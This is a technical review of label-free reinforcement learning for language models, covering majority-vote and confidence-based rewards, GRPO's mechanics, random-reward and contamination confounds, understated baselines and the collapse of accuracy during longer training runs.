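# Whether label-free reinforcement learning for language models stays stable when training is scaled up

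## How reinforcement learning works without labels

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on problems without reference answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a rule gives each response a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Without reference answers, the reward is usually based on how much the responses agree with one another or on the model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities.

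In 2025, several research groups reported that label-free reinforcement learning raises accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, sometimes about as much as training on the true answers does. Some of them also found that accuracy fell again as training continued. The method is the same as reinforcement learning with labels except for the reward.

### Why reference answers are a limit

The labelled method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced. A fixed checking function $v(x,y)$ decides whether response $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct, and training maximizes

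$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

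The check can be simple. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's reasoning model learned partly from a program that matches final answers against a key and another that executes code. Neither program is a trained model, whose errors the policy could exploit.

Someone has to supply the correct answers, though. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) points out that mathematics needs solutions from experts and that code needs thorough test suites and a place to run them. *TTVS* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) adds clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where verified answers are scarce and expensive. Money would solve these problems, but not the one described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025), where a model works on problems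 that no human can answer.

Label-free training doesn't use an answer key, but it still needs problems. In nearly all the mathematics experiments, these come from competition archives and textbook-style collections, where people have already chosen questions with a single, clear answer that is easy to compare. These problems also have known answers, which the researchers withhold from training and use afterwards to check the results.

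### One training step

Shafayat and colleagues describe a complete label-free training step for their method, self-rewarded training (SRT). The other methods differ from SRT only in details.

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, 16 in the experiments. The current policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, which are complete responses drawn at random from its distribution. SRT uses 32 rollouts per prompt. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the most common answer for each prompt becomes its pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Rollouts that end in the pseudo-label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the program can't extract an answer from any of a prompt's rollouts, it drops the prompt.

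The next stage turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than its companions. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict rewards and serve as the baseline. GRPO takes the group average instead, which saves a great deal of memory. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so nine sound steps of reasoning followed by one slip all go down together.

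Last comes the update. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of rollout $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving it further, which keeps single updates small. Many label-free experiments set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty.

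If all the rollouts for a prompt give the same answer, majority voting gives each one a reward of 1. The mean is also 1, so the numerator $r_i-\mathrm{mean}$ is 0 and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any pull back toward the reference model, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. RLVR also gets no signal from prompts that the model always or never solves, but it gives wrong answers a reward of 0, so one correct rollout in a later group would move the update in the right direction. Under majority voting, a single correct rollout among many identical wrong ones gets a reward of 0, and the update makes it less likely.

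That push can be strong. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each of the seven has an advantage of about +0.38 and the eighth has about −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the signal from nearly unanimous groups, but when all eight agree, every advantage is zero.

The average majority-vote reward in a group is the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. A training reward curve that rises toward 1 therefore measures only growing agreement among rollouts.

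A deeper difference from RLVR is that a model-generated reward changes whenever the model does, while a reference answer stays fixed. The same response can therefore earn 1 at the start of training and 0 a hundred steps later.

### The rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides label-free rewards by where the signal originates. An intrinsic reward depends only on the policy's own outputs or probabilities. An external reward uses something the policy does not control, such as program execution, a proof checker or existing text. Majority voting is intrinsic because its pseudo-label comes from the policy, even though the method involves extracting and comparing answers.

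The table lists the main intrinsic rewards, where $a(y)$ is the final answer of response $y$, $n_a$ is the number of rollouts in the group that give answer $a$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $H$ is entropy.

| Reward | Formula | Acts on | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
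| Majority vote | 1 if $a(y)=\arg\max_a n_a$, otherwise 0 | Final answers | TTRL, SRT |
| Semantic cluster | $n_{c(y)}/G$, where $c(y)$ is the cluster of answers with the same meaning | Final answers | EMPO |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$ | Tokens | Intuitor |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(\pi_t)$ | Tokens | EM-RL, RENT |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Tokens | EM-RL |
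| Sequence probability | $\prod_{t}\pi_t(y_t)$ | Tokens | RLSC |

Majority voting is the best-studied of these. SRT uses it, and so does test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *TTRL*. They train directly on a benchmark's unlabelled questions, draw 64 responses per question for the vote, and keep 32 of them for the update. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.

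*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) introduces EMPO, a softer version of the vote. EMPO groups responses by meaning, putting two in the same cluster if each implies the other, and rewards each response according to the size of its cluster. In mathematics, regular expressions can do this sorting. Free-form questions may need a small second language model, which puts EMPO near the border of the intrinsic category, but that model checks only whether two answers match, not whether either is right.

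Rewards on final answers don't depend on how a response got there. They also need answers that a program can extract and compare, so they can't score an essay. Token-level rewards can score any text, since they are computed only from the model's probabilities at each token. They also keep producing a signal when every rollout reaches the same answer, because the model's confidence will still differ between two responses that both end in 12.

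Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty. Written out in full, with $\lvert V\rvert$ for the size of the vocabulary, the reward is

$$-\frac{1}{T\,\lvert V\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{\lvert V\rvert}\log\left(\lvert V\rvert\,\pi_t(j)\right)$$

Self-certainty is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability, and it grows as the distribution moves away from that. It differs from entropy when, for example, the model splits nearly all the probability evenly between two tokens. Entropy reflects the uncertainty between the two, but self-certainty is very high because it averages over the whole vocabulary, and almost every token has a tiny probability. Zhao and colleagues chose the measure partly because earlier work had found it less biased toward long responses than entropy.

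The entropy reward and the average log-probability are closely related. The entropy at a position is the average of $-\log\pi_t$ over the tokens the model might draw there, whereas the log-probability reward uses only the token it drew. He and colleagues call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", which is easy to confuse with token-level entropy.

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks as a response gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of about 0.00003. Average log-probability is the mean of the tokens' log-probabilities, so length alone does not lower it, and it is about −0.105 in both cases.

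### A worked example

Suppose a model answers one problem eight times, and its final answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7 and 9. The correct answer is 15, but the training process has no label showing this.

The most common answer is 12, so 12 is the pseudo-label. The four rollouts that gave it get reward 1 and the other four get 0. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each rollout that answered 12 therefore has an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$, and each of the others has $(0-0.5)/0.5=-1$. (These are round numbers because the standard deviation here divides by eight. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and dividing by seven would give ±0.94.)

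If the label had been the true answer, 15, the two rollouts that answered 15 would have received a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, giving advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Do the rewards match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | No |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | No |
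| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes |

Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the reward that the reference answer would have given. Here it is 2 of 8, or 25 percent. The two matches are the rollouts that answered 7 and 9. Both answers are wrong and differ from the pseudo-label, so they correctly get 0 even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong pseudo-label always gives correct rollouts the wrong reward, so the responses that reached 15 get 0 instead of 1.

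When the pseudo-label is right, every reward is right, but when it is wrong, only the rollouts that match it or give the true answer are scored incorrectly. Reward accuracy is therefore lowest when the model keeps making the same mistake, and high when its mistakes are scattered.

Zuo and colleagues measured how much this matters on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. Early in training, the vote picked the true answer for only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of its responses, so most wrong answers didn't match the pseudo-label either and correctly earned no reward. Rewards can be wrong only when the pseudo-label is wrong, so the 8 percent that were wrong all came from the other 63 percent of problems. Even on those problems,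 only about one in eight rollouts got the wrong reward.

Zuo and colleagues take this as a main reason their method works on problems the model mostly fails. But reward accuracy somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it counts rollouts without regard to whether the update makes their answers more or less likely. If ten of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, three are correct and 51 are scattered across other wrong answers, reward accuracy is 51 of 64, or about 80 percent, yet the only answer that directly gains probability is the shared wrong one. High reward accuracy on a mislabelled problem therefore shows that the update discourages many errors, but not that it encourages a correct answer.

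EMPO's softer reward scores each of the original eight rollouts by the size of its cluster. Each 12 gets 0.5, each 15 gets 0.25, and the 7 and the 9 get 0.125 each, which gives advantages of about +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The update still pushes down the probability of the true answer, 15, but less strongly than that of the 7 or the 9, because two rollouts gave 15 and only one gave each of the others.

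### Measures of what training does

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing many responses per problem and averaging. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. It equals $1-(1-p)^k$ if the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try. Majority accuracy, often written maj@n, is the share of problems on which the most common of $n$ answers is right. On the training problems, majority accuracy equals label accuracy, the share of pseudo-labels that are correct.

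These measures can differ widely for the same model. If the eight rollouts above reflect the model's true probabilities, pass@1 on that problem is 25 percent and pass@8 is about 90 percent. Majority accuracy is close to zero with many samples, because 12 almost always wins the vote. Training that moved all the probability onto 12 would lower pass@8 from about 90 percent to zero, but majority accuracy would barely change.

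Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and it has two common uses that need to stay apart. Entropy over next tokens concerns the wording of a response. Entropy over final answers concerns the conclusions,

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of responses with answer $a$. For the eight rollouts this is 1.75 bits; for a unanimous group it is zero. A model can express one answer in a hundred different ways, which leaves the token entropy high and the answer entropy at zero.

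KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if their distributions are identical and large if the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. Any reported value depends on the choice of reference. The DeepSeek-AI Team periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy during long runs, which resets the divergence to zero however much the model has already changed.

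Collapse is a lasting fall in true accuracy while the training reward stays high or rises. Both halves of the definition matter. Zuo and colleagues also describe failed runs on the AIME problems, with badly chosen settings, in which entropy stayed high throughout; such a model has failed to settle on anything, which is a different fault. (Researchers also use "model collapse" for the degradation of successive models trained on one another's generated text. That is a separate phenomenon.)

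Entropy, KL divergence and the training reward can be computed without labels, but pass@1, majority accuracy and reward accuracy require them. Someone without reference answers would see the reward rise during a collapse and could easily mistake the increase for progress.

### What "scaling up" can mean

Training can grow in several directions, and a method that tolerates growth in one may fail in another.

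Training can be scaled up by running more update steps, possibly on the same problems, or by using more distinct problems, with each possibly seen only once. Zuo and colleagues make 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, while He and colleagues by default make a single pass over DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems.

The number of steps is also a poor unit for comparing studies. Shafayat and colleagues use 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each per step, while He and colleagues use 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each. Both generate 512 rollouts per step, but 500 steps use 8,000 prompts in the first study and 32,000 in the second.

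The number of training steps and the number of problems are also easily confounded within a single study. He and colleagues compare training sets of roughly 8,000 to 56,000 problems and train for one pass over each. At 64 prompts per step, the smallest set takes about 125 steps and the largest about 875. If the large set does worse, either the extra problems or the extra updates could be responsible. Separating the two requires training repeatedly on a small set for as many steps as the large one takes.

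Zuo and colleagues use models with up to 32 billion parameters, whereas He and colleagues compare the stability of 11 models with between 1.5 and 8 billion. A larger model may vote more accurately, but it may also converge faster on whatever is rewarded, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect will be stronger.

Scaling to more domains means training on problems outside mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces for 50 steps, covering 3,200 problems. Zhang and colleagues used 18,000 free-form questions from physics, economics, the social sciences and other fields. The choice of reward limits which domains can be added, because voting requires answers that can be matched, while a token-level reward does not.

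## What the gains on narrow tasks consist of

Most early experiments trained Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math is a variant with extra mathematical training, and a suffix such as 7B gives the number of parameters (7 billion). The table lists the main results as percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Model | Training problems | Test | Before | After | Trained on true answers |
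|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The 30 test problems, 80 passes | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | – |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The 500 test problems, 10 passes | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | – |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 | Average of five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| One-shot entropy minimization | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1, for 10 steps | MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.8 | – |

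Results outside mathematics were mixed. When Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores of six models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, and each model improved less than it did on any of the three mathematics tests. Other methods did better. EMPO made large gains on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train a 3B model only on mathematics, yet its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3 to 15.3. When the model was instead trained on the true answers to the same problems, the score fell to 8.5.

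The one-problem result comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. They lower token-level entropy directly by gradient descent, a method closely related to reinforcement learning with an entropy reward. Training on a single mathematics problem also raised the model from 48.9 to 65.1 on MBPP, a programming test, and from 1.0 to 17.4 on a test of logical reasoning. The problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. They chose it because the model sometimes got it right and sometimes wrong, and checking that requires the answer. The published score is also a peak, and average scores varied by up to a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings. Even so, one word problem and ten updates can't have taught the model much mathematics, so most of those 26 points must come from something it could already do.

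### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how little information a reward needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a large set of math problems, changing only the reward between runs.

| Reward | Responses that get 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
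| Incorrect label | Those matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about any answer, produced about four fifths of the gain from majority voting. The remaining 5.7 points are a better estimate of what the vote itself contributed for this model and test. The vote here is weaker than TTRL's because Shao and colleagues computed the labels once and never updated them. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

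One explanation for the gain from random rewards is GRPO's clipping. Without clipping, random rewards would, on average, push a token's probability up as much as down. But once the ratio of new to old probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$, only negative advantages still move it, and once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$, only positive ones do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through the case $\varepsilon=0.2$. A token with probability 0.85 can't cross the upper limit, which would be 1.02, so any net push on it is upward. A token with probability 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, and stays near where it began. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO came to favor whichever action the starting policy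 preferred, while the older algorithm REINFORCE did not.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues identify one such habit, which is writing Python code in its solutions without running it. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and after training with spurious rewards about 90 percent or more did. Responses with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. If both accuracies stayed fixed, going from 65 to 90 percent code would add about 8 points and a complete switch to code would add 11.5, so the increase in code would explain only part of the 21.4 points gained with the random reward.

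*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, treats the cause as unsettled. It cites one study that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a training signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. But the starting model matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards changed one version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, more than another, although both trained on the same rollouts.

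Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards did little for OLMo2 and Meta's Llama 3 models, or made them worse. They also reran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains on Qwen but, with few exceptions, none elsewhere. This conflicts with the original results from Zuo and colleagues, in which TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH-500 and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 40.8 to 51.0. EMPO also raised the average score of an instruction-tuned 3B Llama model from 20.8 to 26.3, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't train Llama models without instruction tuning, because their answers were too inconsistent. Gao and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B only from 23.6 to 24.3.

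Label-free reinforcement learning also improves models outside the Qwen family, but the gains are usually smaller and harder to reproduce. A result on Qwen alone doesn't show that a label-free reward tracks correctness, because a random reward can do nearly as well on Qwen models. A study also needs a random-reward run on the same model and results from a second model family.

### Better formatting

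A grading program marks a correct solution wrong if it can't find the final answer. Models that have only been pretrained often don't put the answer where instructed, or keep writing after they reach it. Training can raise their scores by correcting these problems, without making the models better at mathematics.

Some of the largest gains clearly come in part from models learning to produce usable answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and produced repetitive text. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1 percent. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families from RENT, an entropy-reward method, but explains that the Qwen2.5-Math models gained so much because they followed instructions poorly and started at or near zero.

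Zhang and colleagues' experiments can be used to measure the effect outside mathematics. They trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with EMPO on free-form questions and tested them on MMLU-Pro. They also tested the models before EMPO training, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples | After EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 |
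| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 |

Five examples recover the whole gain for the smallest model, about 80 percent of it for the 7B model and about 70 percent for the 14B model. But the examples contain human-written reasoning, which EMPO trains without. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the 7B model scored 15.9 before EMPO and 28.8 after. Guessing would be expected to score 25 percent, so the untrained model was mostly failing to give a readable answer.

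Much of TTRL's gain on easy problems may also come from teaching the model to stop and state its answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, the model got 25.9 percent of the easiest problems right, compared with 32.5 percent on the second-hardest level, and its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. Training raised accuracy on the easiest level to 71.2 percent and cut the average length to 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 percent. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge. But the untrained model did no better on easy problems than on hard ones and wrote longer responses to them, so it probably had trouble stopping and stating its answer.

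Prompting alone can have a large effect too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post that accompanies the random-reward experiments, gives an irrelevant prompt that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from the model's, substantially lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

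However, formatting can't explain the whole gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only a filled answer box raised scores by 13.8 points, less than half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Models that already format their answers well also improved. TTRL raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which already had extensive reasoning training, from 51.7 to 69.2 on AIME 2024, or about five more problems out of 30.

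### Understated baselines

If the untrained model's score depends this much on the prompt, a poor prompt inflates every gain measured from that score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about confidence rewards. Most of the reported starting scores were far too low compared with official figures and standardized evaluations. In several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly measured.

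Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 46.7 on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' evaluation, 49.4 in Shao and colleagues', 53.0 in Gao and colleagues', and 64.3 in the standardized evaluation that Chandak and colleagues use. Measured from 64.3, the gain from training on one problem shrinks from 25.8 points to 14.5, and the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained with a format reward scores about a point below the untrained model.

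These subtractions may go too far. On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the critique appeared as *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a commenter pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained model's score as well. The critics agreed that both models should take the same test, but said they knew of no released weights that would allow it. They based their case on the narrower claim that if changing the prompt or the sampling settings gives the same accuracy as training, then training hasn't improved reasoning.

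EMPO's mathematics result holds up better than most. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a system prompt helped the untrained model and used the same prompt before and after training. Their 7B model scored 64.8 on the MATH benchmark before training, in line with the standardized figure, and 78.0 after. This 13-point gain, measured from a fair baseline, is about half the size of the gains other papers report.

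The measured gain also depends on how the model picks its tokens. When Zuo and colleagues sampled responses at random, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 7.7 to 15.8. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model scored 20.0 both before and after training. On this test, training made random samples more like the model's greedy responses, which scored no better than before.

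### Contaminated benchmarks

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining, so they gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked them to continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6 percent of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen also completed 42 percent of a set of 83 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems and 20 percent of AIME 2024, but none of AIME 2025.

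Wu and colleagues built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards work on MATH-500 because they help the model retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

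The audit is convincing evidence that Qwen has memorized much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the label-free gains. Wu and colleagues tested random rewards, inverted rewards and wrong majority labels, but not ordinary majority voting. Their arithmetic problems also have long decimal answers that a model almost never gets exactly right, so they resemble competition mathematics only loosely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the contamination appears only in evaluation sets, and that its own training data isn't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This limits the role contamination could play during training, but a memorized test would still inflate the final score.

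The stronger counterevidence comes from Minerva Math, which passes the audit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only 0.4 percent of its problems, yet EMPO raised the model's score from 15.1 to 40.4, and one-shot entropy minimization raised it from 11.0 to 35.3. Memorized answers can hardly explain those gains. Better formatting still could, and it probably explains part of them because the starting scores were low.

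### Comparison with the untrained model's vote

Training on majority-vote labels might improve a model only until a single response is as good as the untrained model's majority vote. In appendix C.4 of their study, He and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 1,024 votes per problem from the untrained models, by which point extra votes hardly changed the result.

| Model | Untrained, vote of 32 | Untrained, vote of 1,024 | One response after TTRL |
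|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 68.1 |

The trained models beat the old vote by 11.6 and 17.3 points. He et al. give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to Zuo et al.'s published AMC scores, so the comparison is probably on AMC. On AIME 2024 itself, the trained 7B model averages 40.2 percent against the early vote's 37 percent, a difference of about one problem.

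Training can make the model more accurate than its original majority vote because TTRL takes a new vote at every step and because what the model learns on one problem carries over to others. In the earlier example, the wrong answer 12 outvoted the correct answer 15, and updates on that problem alone would make 12 more common. But if training on other problems leads the model to finish its calculations or use a more reliable method, 15 may win the vote, and from then on the model is rewarded for that answer.

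He and colleagues conclude that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems than before. Their comparison rules out, at least on AMC, that training only copies the untrained model's majority vote. It doesn't establish a new ability, because the untrained model can also produce correct answers that come second in the vote and so don't count. Zhang and colleagues found that their untrained model caught up with the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. The untrained model's vote is also easy to beat if many of its responses hit the length limit or put the answer where the program can't find it. A fairer comparison would take that vote under the prompt and length limit that suit the untrained model best.

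## What happens when training is made larger or longer

Most of the gains described so far come from short runs, small sets of problems or the best checkpoint of a longer run. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with SRT, their majority-vote method, on all 17,398 problems in DAPO. They tracked its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it trained on. Accuracy roughly doubled, peaked between 400 and 600 steps, and then collapsed. A parallel run with rewards based on the true answers kept improving slowly past that point.

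### More steps

At 16 problems per step, one pass over DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. When the model's accuracy peaked, it had seen only 37 to 55 percent of the problems, each once, so repetition can't have started the decline. SRT's peak accuracy was about 75 percent of the final accuracy reached by training on true answers. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model rose suddenly, and by step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with 1.

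Early in training, the label-free run improved about as fast as the labelled one. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared training updates based on majority votes with updates based on true answers. Averaged over many problems, the two point in the same direction, because the errors from wrong pseudo-labels are mostly unrelated to one another and cancel out. This match between single updates does not extend to a whole run. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways on the same problems, the model trained on true answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems.

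Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on other sets of problems. The step counts below assume 16 problems per step.

| Training set | Problems | Length of training | Accuracy on the three contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | Just over 1 pass, 1,200 steps | Collapses after 400–600 steps |
| MATH-12k | 12,000 | More than 2 passes, over 1,500 steps | Collapses after the second pass |
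| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | 10 passes, about 575 steps | No collapse |
| Easiest third of DAPO | About 5,800 | 3 passes, about 1,090 steps | No collapse |

The AIME run made ten passes over its problems but ended at about the step where the DAPO run was peaking, so it may have stopped too early to collapse. The run on the easy third of DAPO is better evidence of stability, since it had as many steps as a full pass over DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder problems bring collapse sooner, though they warn that the easy set might still cause a collapse if training went on longer. The MATH-12k run fits their suspicion, since its problems are easier than DAPO's and the model lasted about three times as many steps.

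He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on DAPO with majority voting. At first it matched or beat the same model trained on true answers. Then reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They then combined all the settings that had made training more stable in separate tests and trained the model for longer. It still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after nearly four passes over DAPO.

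That is about twice as many steps as SRT took to reach its peak, and about eight times as many problems, counting repeats, because He and colleagues use 64 problems per step instead of 16. The figures aren't quite comparable, since SRT's marks a peak and theirs marks a collapse.

The pattern also appears with other intrinsic rewards. He et al. tested five on the same model and problems. The two entropy rewards and sequence probability failed fastest, while majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. They conclude that training with any intrinsic reward eventually collapses, and that the choice of reward affects only when. The evidence for this is weakest for self-certainty, because models trained with it neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of rollouts.

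Longer runs on a fixed set of problems make collapse look less inevitable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four label-free methods on five models and six benchmarks. It always trained models on the benchmark's own questions and reported accuracy at the final checkpoint, not the best one. Training on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro ran for 80 passes, or about 3,400 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training with TTRL.

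| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 |

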